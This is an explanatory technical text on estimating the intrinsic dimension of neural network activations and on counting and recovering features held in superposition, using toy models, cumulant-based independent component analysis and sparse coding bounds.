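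Estimating a high intrinsic dimension accurately takes an impractically large sample. In a 100-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with one ten-thousandth of the volume has sides 91% as long, so if 10,000 points are spread evenly through the large cube, even nearest neighbours are far apart. The estimators' assumption that density is constant between neighbours then fails, and the estimates tend to be too low. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, and Schulte and Rügamer found that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension.

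### Layer profiles in trained networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, using 500 images from each of seven categories. The estimates generally rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks, they peaked at 100–120, between 20% and 40% of the way through. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) closely reproduced the AlexNet profile, with medians of 29.7 at the input, 69.1 at the first pooling layer and 17.2 at the output.

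In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 neurons depending on the network, a larger sample from all categories gave estimates of intrinsic dimension from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates classified new images more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate.

These estimates depend on more than the covariance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the top 200 or so principal directions captured 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave an estimate of about 18 dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance. TwoNN gave a much higher estimate for this data, and the estimate kept rising with the sample size.

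Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension in five language models with 4,096 activations per layer: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They drew samples of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, from three collections of text and recorded the activations at the last token, the only one with access to the whole sequence. They estimated the dimension with Gride, using a neighbour rank at which the estimate was stable, usually around 32.

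The estimates were on the order of 10. In four of the models they were high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, and in OPT from layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the estimates stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, the peak developed during training. It also grew with model size, but not in proportion to layer width.

Probes trained on the activations reached their highest accuracy, or close to it, on tests of syntax and meaning within the peak, while information about sentence length declined. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error. That figure comes from only 15 combinations of model and text collection, and Cheng and colleagues say a causal link still needs testing.

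Two papers from 2026 found similar profiles. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports TwoNN estimates that peak at about 19–22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, or 1–3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* used sequences of 100 words and also found a peak in the middle layers, with a second one near the end of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Bereska and colleagues compare their count of effective features in Pythia-70M, which peaks in early layers, to the intrinsic dimension profiles of image classifiers, but a similar shape doesn't mean that the two methods measure the same thing.

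### Do the profiles show the true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimension of the activations can't rise from one layer to the next. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L. Such a layer sends every point within distance r of x to a point within distance Lr of the output for x, so the ball around the output contains at least as much probability as the ball around x. The pointwise dimension measures how fast this probability falls as r shrinks, and it can't fall faster at the output than at the input, so the dimension can't increase. Yet estimates of the dimension rise in early layers, even within a single image category.

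The problem is more basic for language models, because a finite vocabulary and finite sequences allow only countably many inputs. The activations therefore form a countable set of points, which has dimension zero, so an estimate of 20 must describe something other than the dimension of that set.

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1. For example, if distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 21, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the maximum-likelihood dimension estimate from that ratio rises from about 10 to about 20. Layer width can't explain the change because it is constant within each model. The estimates rose and fell with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank. Schulte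 and Rügamer suggest that the profiles mostly reflect how widely variance is spread across linear directions.

Their proof shows that a rising profile can't reflect a rising true dimension. It could still reflect an increase in the number of soft directions at the scale of the sample, which is what Facco and colleagues wanted to measure. A layer can raise that number by shrinking a dominant direction, without adding any coordinates. Ansuini and colleagues think estimates rise in image classifiers because early layers do this when they remove differences in brightness and contrast that are irrelevant to the category. In a small digit classifier, estimates rose in the early layers when a brightness offset was added to the images, but not without it.

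The relationship between intrinsic dimension and covariance is less settled. Ansuini and colleagues found that the number of principal directions needed for 90% of the variance had a similar profile in trained and untrained VGG-16 networks, but the TwoNN profile was flat in the untrained network. So the two kinds of measure can differ, even if they move together in trained language models.

### The ideal estimate for sparse features

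In the pentagon example, with five features and two neurons, suppose that each input activates exactly one feature and that all five are active equally often. The active feature's value varies continuously between 0 and 1. The activations then form five line segments that meet at the origin. The participation ratio is still 2. Near a typical point only one value can change, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. With 50 evenly spaced features, the participation ratio would still be 2 and the intrinsic dimension would still be 1.

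The same reasoning applies to larger layers. The following argument is derived from the linear feature model, not from experiments. Suppose exactly k features are active on each input, and call them the active set. If their directions are linearly independent and their values vary continuously and independently, the activations with a given active set fill a k-dimensional piece of the space. All the activations together form the union of these pieces, one for each active set.

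A typical point is on one piece, at some distance from any piece that doesn't contain it. A small enough ball around the point therefore contains only k-dimensional data, so the pointwise dimension is k. The total number of features, M, affects how many pieces exist but not the dimension of each piece. This table gives three examples for a layer of 50 neurons:

| Total features (M) | Active features (k) | Ideal local dimension | Possible active sets |
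|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | about $3 \times 10^{41}$ |
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | about $4 \times 10^{81}$ |

The intrinsic dimension equals k only under certain assumptions. As in the earlier example with three neurons, features that are fully on or off add no dimensions, and features that share one value together add only one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows each feature to occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and notes that the feature's own manifold may have fewer dimensions than that subspace. For example, a time-of-day feature that moved around a fixed circle would occupy a two-dimensional subspace but add only one to the intrinsic dimension.

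### Why real samples rarely reach the ideal

A nearest-neighbour estimate can equal k only if a point's neighbours are on the same piece as the point, and so have the same active set. In the pentagon example, 1,000 inputs give about 200 points per segment. Except close to the origin, each point's two nearest neighbours are on its own segment, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1.

Now suppose the plane contains 5,000 feature directions and the sample still has 1,000 inputs. About 82% of the points are alone on their segments, so their nearest neighbours are on other segments. The sample looks like a filled disc, and TwoNN gives about 2, which is the width of the layer. The true local dimension is still 1, the number of active features, but the sample is too small to show it.

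The shortage is much worse in larger layers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible active sets. If all sets are equally likely, with 100 features and three active at a time, it takes about 323,000 inputs for a point to share its active set with two others on average. Those two must also be closer to the point than any input with a different set. With 1,000 features and 20 active, the chance that any two of 10,000 inputs have the same set is around 1 in $10^{34}$. Real features tend to occur together, which makes some sets much more common than this calculation assumes, but most inputs would probably still lack neighbours with exactly the same set.

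Intrinsic dimension estimates of 19–22 in language models don't imply that k, the number of features active on each input, is about 20. The estimate can be higher than k when neighbouring points have different sets of active features, and lower when the sample is small, features are correlated or a few features have very large values. Without knowing the size of each effect, a researcher can't use the estimate even as an upper or lower bound on k.

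## Counting features when the true features are known

Researchers can't check a count of a trained language model's features because nobody knows the true ones. They therefore test their measures on toy models, small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose. After training, they can read the vector for each feature from the weights. Different ways of counting still give different results when some features have short vectors or overlap heavily.

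### The toy model

The standard toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. It passes M feature values through N neurons and tries to rebuild them:

1. Draw each feature value $f_i$. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the N activations $x = Wf$, as in the linear feature model.
3. Rebuild the values as $f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$. The bias b adds a learned constant to each output, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
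4. Compute the loss $\sum_i I_i (f_i - f'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average loss. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the N most important features at right angles and drops the rest, at any sparsity. With the ReLU, it keeps more features when each is active less often. Given two neurons and five features of varying importance, it kept two features when all were always active, four in two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five in a pentagon at 90%.

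The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Suppose all the directions have length 1 and only one feature is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, each feature's output is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active feature's direction: 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far features. The ReLU removes the negative errors without changing the active feature's output. A negative bias can remove the two errors of 0.31 as well, but it also lowers the active feature's output, so the network lengthens its directions to compensate. If several features are active at once, their errors add up and this filtering often fails, but sparsity makes such inputs rare.

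The network keeps the most important features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network with eight neurons on 32 features at 95% sparsity, with each feature 10% less important than the one before. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) exactly solves a related toy model, in which a network with quadratic neurons has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The most important features get a dimension each, those in a middle range of importance share dimensions, and the network ignores the rest. The middle range exists only if the feature values have a kurtosis k, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, large values, above 3. The most important feature in this range can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as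 important as the least important one. For features that are active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, k is 1.8/p. Features therefore share dimensions only if p is below 0.6, and at p = 0.05 the limit (k − 1)/2 is 17.5.

### Squared length per neuron

In these networks, a represented feature has a direction of length close to 1 and a dropped feature has one close to 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives a rough count of the represented features. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, and dividing it by the width gives features per neuron:

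$$\frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

For a pentagon with directions of length 1, this is 5/2 = 2.5. Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse, dimensions per feature, for networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. As they increased the sparsity, the value stayed near 1 over a wide range of sparsities, and then near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the features formed opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension. Bereska and colleagues use features per neuron as a baseline for their own measure, but note that it was never meant as a general measure of superposition.

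The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the lengths of the feature vectors. To remove the pentagon's errors of 0.31 and still output 1 for a value of 1, the network needs feature vectors with a squared length of 1.45, along with a bias of −0.45. The measure then gives 3.6 features per neuron, although five features in two neurons is only 2.5 per neuron. The same overcounting happens in training. Bal reports an average squared length of about 1.40 in a network with 160 features and 20 neurons, so the measure gives about 11.2 features per neuron instead of 8.

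### Per-feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single features, the fraction of a dimension that each one gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature, including feature $i$ itself, onto this direction. It measures how many features share the direction.

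For the pentagon, the denominator is 2.5, the same sum of squared cosines as in the covariance calculation. Each feature therefore has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five add up to 2. Lengthening all the directions by the same factor doesn't change these values, because the factor cancels.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
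| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature in their trained networks, the values clustered at fractions like these. Larger arrangements often split into smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair pointing in opposite directions, perpendicular to the triangle. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, which adds up to 3 across the five features.

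### Why the dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the width

In each of these examples, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues, who call the same quantity capacity, give an interpretation that helps explain why. If the features are independent and have equal variance, projecting the activations onto $w_i$ gives an estimate of feature i whose squared correlation with the true value equals $D_i$. In the pentagon, this estimate explains 40% of each feature's variance.

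Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof of the limit. Let $F = WW^\top$, an N-by-N matrix, and assume that the feature directions span the whole layer, so that F has an inverse. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of $D_i$ by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ gives

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{w_i^\top F w_i}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\lVert w_i \rVert^4$ is at most $(w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i)$, so

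$$D_i \le w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$$

The right-hand side summed over all features is the trace of $F^{-1}WW^\top$, which equals N because this product is the N-by-N identity matrix. If the directions don't span the layer, the same argument with a pseudo-inverse gives the rank of W as the limit.

For independent features with equal variance, the right-hand side is the fraction of feature i's variance that the best linear decoder can explain. With N activations, these fractions add up to at most N, however many features there are. For example, fifty evenly spaced directions in a plane each have a dimensionality of 0.04, for a total of 2.

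The total can also be less than N. Two directions of length 1 that are 45 degrees apart each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, for a total of 4/3. A linear decoder could still recover both features perfectly, but only by using directions other than the features' own. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total reaches N only when the features divide into groups at right angles to each other and the directions in each group are balanced, as in the pentagon.

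Trained toy models come close to this limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them, each with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 neurons. The total was approximately N throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the same for networks that represent 16–17 features in 5 dimensions and 41–46 in 20.

The total therefore measures how many dimensions the features use, and a network with no superposition can have the same total as one with thousands of features. Each feature's dimensionality is more informative. If the features are packed efficiently and all have a dimensionality of 0.4, there are 2.5 features per dimension.

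### Does a negligible feature score 1?

Bal warns that per-feature dimensionality has a blind spot, because a feature with a negligible direction can score 1, as if it had a dimension to itself. The example has two neurons and three features:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 10^{-6} \\ 0 & 1 & 10^{-6} \end{pmatrix}$$

The third direction has a squared length of $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so the network has effectively dropped that feature. But the formula in Bal's paper differs from the original because it doesn't scale $w_i$ to length 1 in the denominator, $\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$.

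| | Bal's formula | Original formula |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Denominator | about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | about 1 |
| Score of the third feature | about 1 | about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

The original formula correctly gives the negligible feature a score of practically zero, so the blind spot in this example comes from the missing normalisation. Bal reports that automated tests confirm the unnormalised formula on perpendicular features and on an opposite pair, but these tests can't detect the omission if every direction has length 1, because the two formulas then agree.

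The omission also affects one of Bal's findings. In the network with 160 features and 20 neurons, every feature scored about 0.08, below Bal's 0.1 threshold for a possibly dropped feature. Because the directions were long, Bal concluded that the network represented all the features in a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". Bal's formula gives the original score divided by the squared length, which is about 1.40 here. If the reported scores come from that formula, the original scores would be about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, which is above the threshold and would count as ordinary superposition. Their sum would rise from about 13 to about 18, close to the limit of 20 and consistent with the near-saturation that Ivanov and colleagues found.

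Scherlis and colleagues note that, for almost any direction, a feature's score under the original formula tends to zero as its vector shrinks. The exception is a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, where even a negligible feature can score 1. This requires a dimension that no other feature uses, so it can't happen when the other features already span the layer.

Bal's advice to check the length as well is still sound, because a low score is ambiguous. A feature scores 0.1 if the network represents it at full length but on one axis shared with nine others of equal length. It also scores 0.1 if the network has nearly dropped it, leaving it with a squared length of 0.11 on an axis shared with one feature of length 1.

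### The participation ratio of feature lengths

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, count represented features from the lengths alone:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^4}$$

This is the participation ratio again, with the squared lengths of the M feature directions in place of the N eigenvalues, so it can be as high as M. For the pentagon it is 5, and it stays 5 if all the directions become longer by the same factor.

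Guo and colleagues distinguish two regimes of superposition. In the partial regime, the number of features the network represents, r, is greater than the number of neurons, N, but less than the total number of features, M. In the full regime, r equals M. They trained networks of different widths on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active on each input. In narrow networks, some features had lengths near 1 and the rest had lengths near 0, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the width increased, the group near 0 shrank and eventually disappeared. At every width, r was greater than N.

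The critical width, at which the network first represents every feature, depends mainly on how many features are active at once. If an average of k out of M features are active, Guo and colleagues predict a critical width proportional to $k \ln(M/k)$. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as neurons are added, and above it the loss is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons.

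Because r is an order-2 count, it undercounts features whose lengths vary. If 5,000 features have a squared length of 1 and another 5,000 have 0.5, r is 9,000, although the network represents all 10,000. Guo and colleagues found that frequent features get longer directions, so this error matters when some features are more frequent than others.

The ratio also doesn't depend on the angles between feature directions. Five features with the same direction have an r of 5, but the activations reveal only the sum of their values.

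### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues count features by whether a decoder can recover them. They score the recovery of feature i by the fraction of its variance that the decoder's estimate $\hat{f}_i$ explains:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

The researcher chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a class of decoders, such as linear maps or linear maps followed by a ReLU. The researcher then finds the largest set of features such that a single decoder from the class recovers every feature in the set with $R^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and each feature's direction overlaps with that of another feature in the set. The packing degree is the size of this set divided by $N$.

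The smallest example is the earlier pair of features that share one neuron in opposite directions, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The ReLU decoder, which estimates $f_1$ as ReLU(x) and $f_2$ as ReLU(−x), is wrong only when both features are active. This happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 1 for each feature. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

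$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the best linear decoder, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and x. If v is the variance of each feature, their covariance is v and the variance of x is 2v, so

$$R^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \times 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is also the per-feature dimensionality of an opposite pair.

The ReLU decoder isn't the best possible one. When x is 0, it could output the probability that both features are active instead of zero. This gives the highest $R^2$ that any decoder can reach:

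| Probability p | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ReLU decoder beats the linear one only when p is below 1/3. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ReLU decoder recovers both features when p is at most about 0.09, so the packing degree is 2. For linear decoders, the packing degree is 0 at any tolerance below one half. The packing degree of a layer therefore depends on the tolerance, the decoder class and how often the features are active.

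The table below applies the total-based measures to four arrangements of directions of length 1 in a layer with two neurons. For the packing degree, the features are independent and very rare, the tolerance is 0.1 and any decoder is allowed.

| Arrangement | Squared length per neuron | Sum of $D_i$ | Participation ratio of lengths | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
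| Two opposite pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Five identical directions | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The packing degree is the only measure that distinguishes the pentagon from five identical directions by whether the features can be recovered. It gives two perpendicular features a score of 0, even though both are perfectly readable, because it counts only features in superposition, whose directions overlap, and leaves out those with a dimension of their own.

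A high packing degree doesn't guarantee recovery on every input, because $R^2$ is an average. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a triangle. A ReLU decoder exactly recovers any feature that is active alone. But if all three are active with the same value, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, so no decoder can tell this input from one where no feature is active.

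All these measures require known feature directions, which makes them hard to apply outside toy models. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) computed per-feature dimensionality from the weights of ordinary feed-forward networks. They point out that there is no standard way to extend the measure to these networks, and that the scores can't be checked because the relevant features are generally unknown. The scores also changed considerably with a training setting that rescales the network's output.

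## How sparsity makes more features than dimensions distinguishable

In a toy model, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights. In a trained network they usually have only the activations, whose covariance sets a minimum number of features but no maximum. To separate more features than the layer has dimensions, they need to use other properties of the data. If the features are independent and non-Gaussian, higher-order statistics contain a separate term for each feature direction. If few features are active at once, algorithms can also search for a set of directions, only a few of which are needed to explain each activation.

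### Fourth-order cumulants

Cumulants are statistics whose values for a sum of independent variables equal the sum of their values for each variable. The second-order cumulant is the variance. For a variable $f$ with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[f^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2$. It is zero for a Gaussian variable and positive for one that is usually zero and occasionally large. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3.

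A layer has one fourth-order cumulant for every choice of four neurons a, b, c and d, with repeats allowed. For activations with mean zero, *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the formula

$$C_{abcd} = \mathbb{E}[x_a x_b x_c x_d] - \mathbb{E}[x_a x_b]\,\mathbb{E}[x_c x_d] - \mathbb{E}[x_a x_c]\,\mathbb{E}[x_b x_d] - \mathbb{E}[x_a x_d]\,\mathbb{E}[x_b x_c]$$

If the features are independent, the covariance and the fourth-order cumulants both split into one term per feature:

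$$\Sigma_x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i\, w_i w_i^\top \qquad\qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\, w_i \otimes w_i \otimes w_i \otimes w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of feature i, $c_i$ is its fourth-order cumulant, and ⊗ means the term contains every product of four entries of $w_i$. The second sum constrains the directions much more tightly than the first. With 512 neurons, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while C has about 2.9 billion.

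The pentagon and the perpendicular pair of features have the same covariance, but their fourth-order cumulants differ unless the individual features' cumulants are all zero, as they are for Gaussian features. Along a direction t of length 1, the cumulant of the activations is $\sum_i c_i (w_i \cdot t)^4$. If each of the pentagon's features has cumulant c, this sum is 1.875c in every direction. If each feature of the pair has cumulant c′, the sum is c′ along either axis and c′/2 halfway between them.

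### Counting and recovering directions from cumulants

Signal-processing researchers developed cumulant methods for blind source separation, in which several receivers each record a different mixture of unknown signals. The receivers correspond to neurons and the signals to features. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the version that assumes the signals are independent, and it is called overcomplete when there are more signals than receivers.

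De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, describe an algorithm called FOOBI that both counts the signals and finds their directions:

1. Estimate the fourth-order cumulants and arrange them in a matrix with N² rows and N² columns, one for each pair of neurons.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the estimated number of features.
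3. Find combinations of the eigenvectors that have rank one when rearranged as N-by-N matrices. Each one is a multiple of $w_i w_i^\top$ for some feature i.
4. Read the direction $w_i$ from each of these matrices.

The count in step 2 is a matrix rank, as is the minimum count from the covariance, but each feature now contributes the matrix $w_i w_i^\top$ instead of the vector $w_i$. Symmetric N-by-N matrices form a space of N(N+1)/2 dimensions, so the rank can reach N(N+1)/2 instead of N. The rank equals M if the matrices $w_i w_i^\top$ are linearly independent and every feature has a nonzero cumulant.

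In a layer with two neurons, the rank can be at most 3. It is 2 for the perpendicular pair and 3 for three features in a triangle, so both counts are correct, even though the two arrangements can have the same covariance. The rank is also 3 for the pentagon, which is a correct lower bound but two short of the actual five features. In a layer of 512 neurons, the maximum rank would be 131,328.

De Lathauwer and colleagues tested FOOBI on simulated antenna signals. With four receivers and five signals, it was more accurate than BIRTH, a method based on sixth-order cumulants, except when two directions nearly coincided. Another simulation used 25 signals and 18 channels. There they calculated the cumulants exactly and then added noise to them, so the test didn't include the error from estimating them from a sample.

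Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, point out that earlier methods for overcomplete ICA, including FOOBI, gave no guarantees on the number of samples or the computing time. Their own method takes higher derivatives of the logarithm of the data's Fourier transform at random points, which also gives one term per feature. With fourth-order derivatives it can recover up to N(N+1)/2 directions, and higher orders raise the limit. The linear independence this requires holds with probability 1 for random directions.

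The computing time and the number of samples are both polynomial, but the sample bound depends on Mᵏ, where M is the number of features and k is at least 6 when the derivatives are fourth-order. For 100,000 features, M⁶ is 10³⁰. The guarantee shows that recovery is possible in principle, but doesn't make it practical for a language model.

### Where cumulants fail

Fourth-order cumulants can't always determine the count, even with unlimited data. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, study q independent features in a plane whose directions lie on equally spaced lines. They scale the directions so that the covariance is the identity matrix. If every feature has excess kurtosis a and q is at least 3, the fourth-order cumulant is the same in every direction:

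$$\frac{3a}{2q}$$

The excess kurtosis of the activations along a direction depends only on the ratio of the features' excess kurtosis to their number. It is 0.6 for five features with an excess kurtosis of 2, seven with 2.8 or ten with 4. The pentagon therefore has the same covariance and fourth-order cumulants as a regular heptagon whose features have 1.4 times the excess kurtosis.

Higher-order cumulants distinguish the pentagon from the heptagon. If the features have symmetric distributions, every cumulant of the pentagon below order 10 is the same in all directions. If the features are never negative, as in the toy models, their fifth-order cumulants are usually non-zero, and the pentagon's fifth-order cumulant then varies with direction, repeating every fifth of a turn, while the heptagon's is zero in every direction.

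The complete distribution of the activations contains all of this information. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite the known result that this distribution determines the directions of independent non-Gaussian features, up to order and scale, if and only if no two directions lie on the same line. They extend the result to allow one Gaussian feature, which might represent noise. For almost all choices of directions in a layer of N neurons, the distribution then still determines the directions if there are at most N(N−1)/2 of them, or 130,816 for 512 neurons, but not if there are more than N(N−1)/2 + 1.

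The condition that no two directions share a line excludes the simplest example of superposition, two features with opposite directions. The activation $x = f_1 - f_2$ has the same distribution whether it comes from two features or from one feature with values −1, 0 and 1. Independence alone doesn't determine which description is right, but if features can't be negative, there must be two.

Even when the distribution determines the directions, estimating them may take too much data. Xiao and colleagues give the example of ten features in a plane, with lines 18 degrees apart. Suppose a researcher knows the number of features, their distribution and their spacing, but not their common rotation. Estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with at least 75% probability, whatever its true value, takes at least 60 million observations. The required number of observations grows exponentially with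 the number of features in the plane.

This example is unusually hard because its ten directions are spaced evenly in only two dimensions and its features aren't sparse. Sparse features are easier to tell apart. If each of the pentagon's features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, 90% of the non-zero activations have exactly one active feature. Those points lie exactly on five rays from the origin, which the researcher could count on a plot. De Lathauwer and colleagues note that many methods for sparse signals search for such directions.

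Counting rays doesn't work when many features are active at once on every input. In a wide layer with random directions and independent on-off features, a typical neuron's excess kurtosis is about 3/k, where k is the average number of active features. For k = 100 it is 0.03, so each neuron's activations look almost Gaussian. The total number of features, M, doesn't appear in this formula because rarer features have a higher kurtosis, which cancels the effect of their greater number.

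### Recovering sparse values when the directions are known

Suppose a researcher already knows the direction matrix W and wants the feature values on one input. When M exceeds N, the equation x = Wf has infinitely many solutions. The researcher can choose the solution with the fewest non-zero values, but searching through every possible active set takes too long. Basis pursuit instead minimises the sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm:

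$$\min_f \sum_i |f_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf = x$$

This problem is much easier to solve, and under suitable conditions has the same answer.

The pentagon shows when the method works. Its features are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, and their values must be non-negative. In the table, every active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Activation | Code with the smallest L1 norm | Correct? |
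|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_1$ | feature 1 at 1 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | $w_1 + w_2$ | features 1 and 2 at 1 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | $w_1 + w_3 = 0.62\,w_2$ | feature 2 at 0.62 | no |

In the last row, the two active features produce exactly the same activation as feature 2 alone at a lower value. Any method that prefers sparse codes will wrongly choose feature 2, because that code has one non-zero value instead of two. Without the non-negativity requirement, basis pursuit would also replace the correct pair of features 1 and 2 with a negative value of feature 4, because $w_1 + w_2$ equals −1.62 times $w_4$.

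More generally, an activation comes from only one code with at most k non-zero values if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k neurons. This is because two different codes of this kind differ by a vector with at most 2k non-zero values, and W cannot map that vector to zero if the directions are independent. Any two directions of the pentagon are linearly independent, so the condition guarantees that one active feature at a time can be recovered from two neurons.

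### How much the directions must overlap

Guarantees for larger layers depend on how far apart the feature directions can be. For directions of length 1, the total squared overlap is at least M(M−N)/N. Dividing by the M(M−1) ordered pairs of different features gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of this average. This limit is the Welch bound:

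$$\max_{i \ne j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{M - N}{N(M-1)}}$$

For three features and two neurons, the bound is 0.5, which a triangle attains. For the pentagon, the bound is 0.61 but the largest overlap is 0.81, so the bound isn't always attainable. With a million features and 4,096 neurons, the bound is 0.0156, and adding more features barely changes it because it approaches $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 1/64 here, as M grows.

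Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 features are active with value 1 and each has an overlap of 0.0156 with the same inactive feature, the total interference on that feature could reach 1.56, more than the signal of 1 from an active feature. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.16. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on whether a decoder must handle the worst combination of active features or only a typical one.

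### How many neurons a million features need

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* compares two decoders for inputs with at most $k$ of $M$ features active. The first uses sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit, which adapts its solution to each input and needs a width of order $k \log(M/k)$ for suitable directions, including random ones. The second is a single fixed linear map that must read every feature to within a chosen error on every possible input. The paper proves that the linear map needs a width of order at least $(k^2/\log k)\log(M/k)$, and that order $k^2 \log M$ is enough.

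*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) only requires the linear map to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. A width of order $k \log M$ is then enough. The table gives the values of these expressions for a million features with 100 active, using natural logarithms and omitting all constants.

| Decoder | Expression | Value |
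|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | $k \ln(M/k)$ | 921 |
| Linear map, high probability on a given active set | $k \ln M$ | 1,382 |
| Linear map, every input: necessary width | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(M/k)$ | 20,000 |
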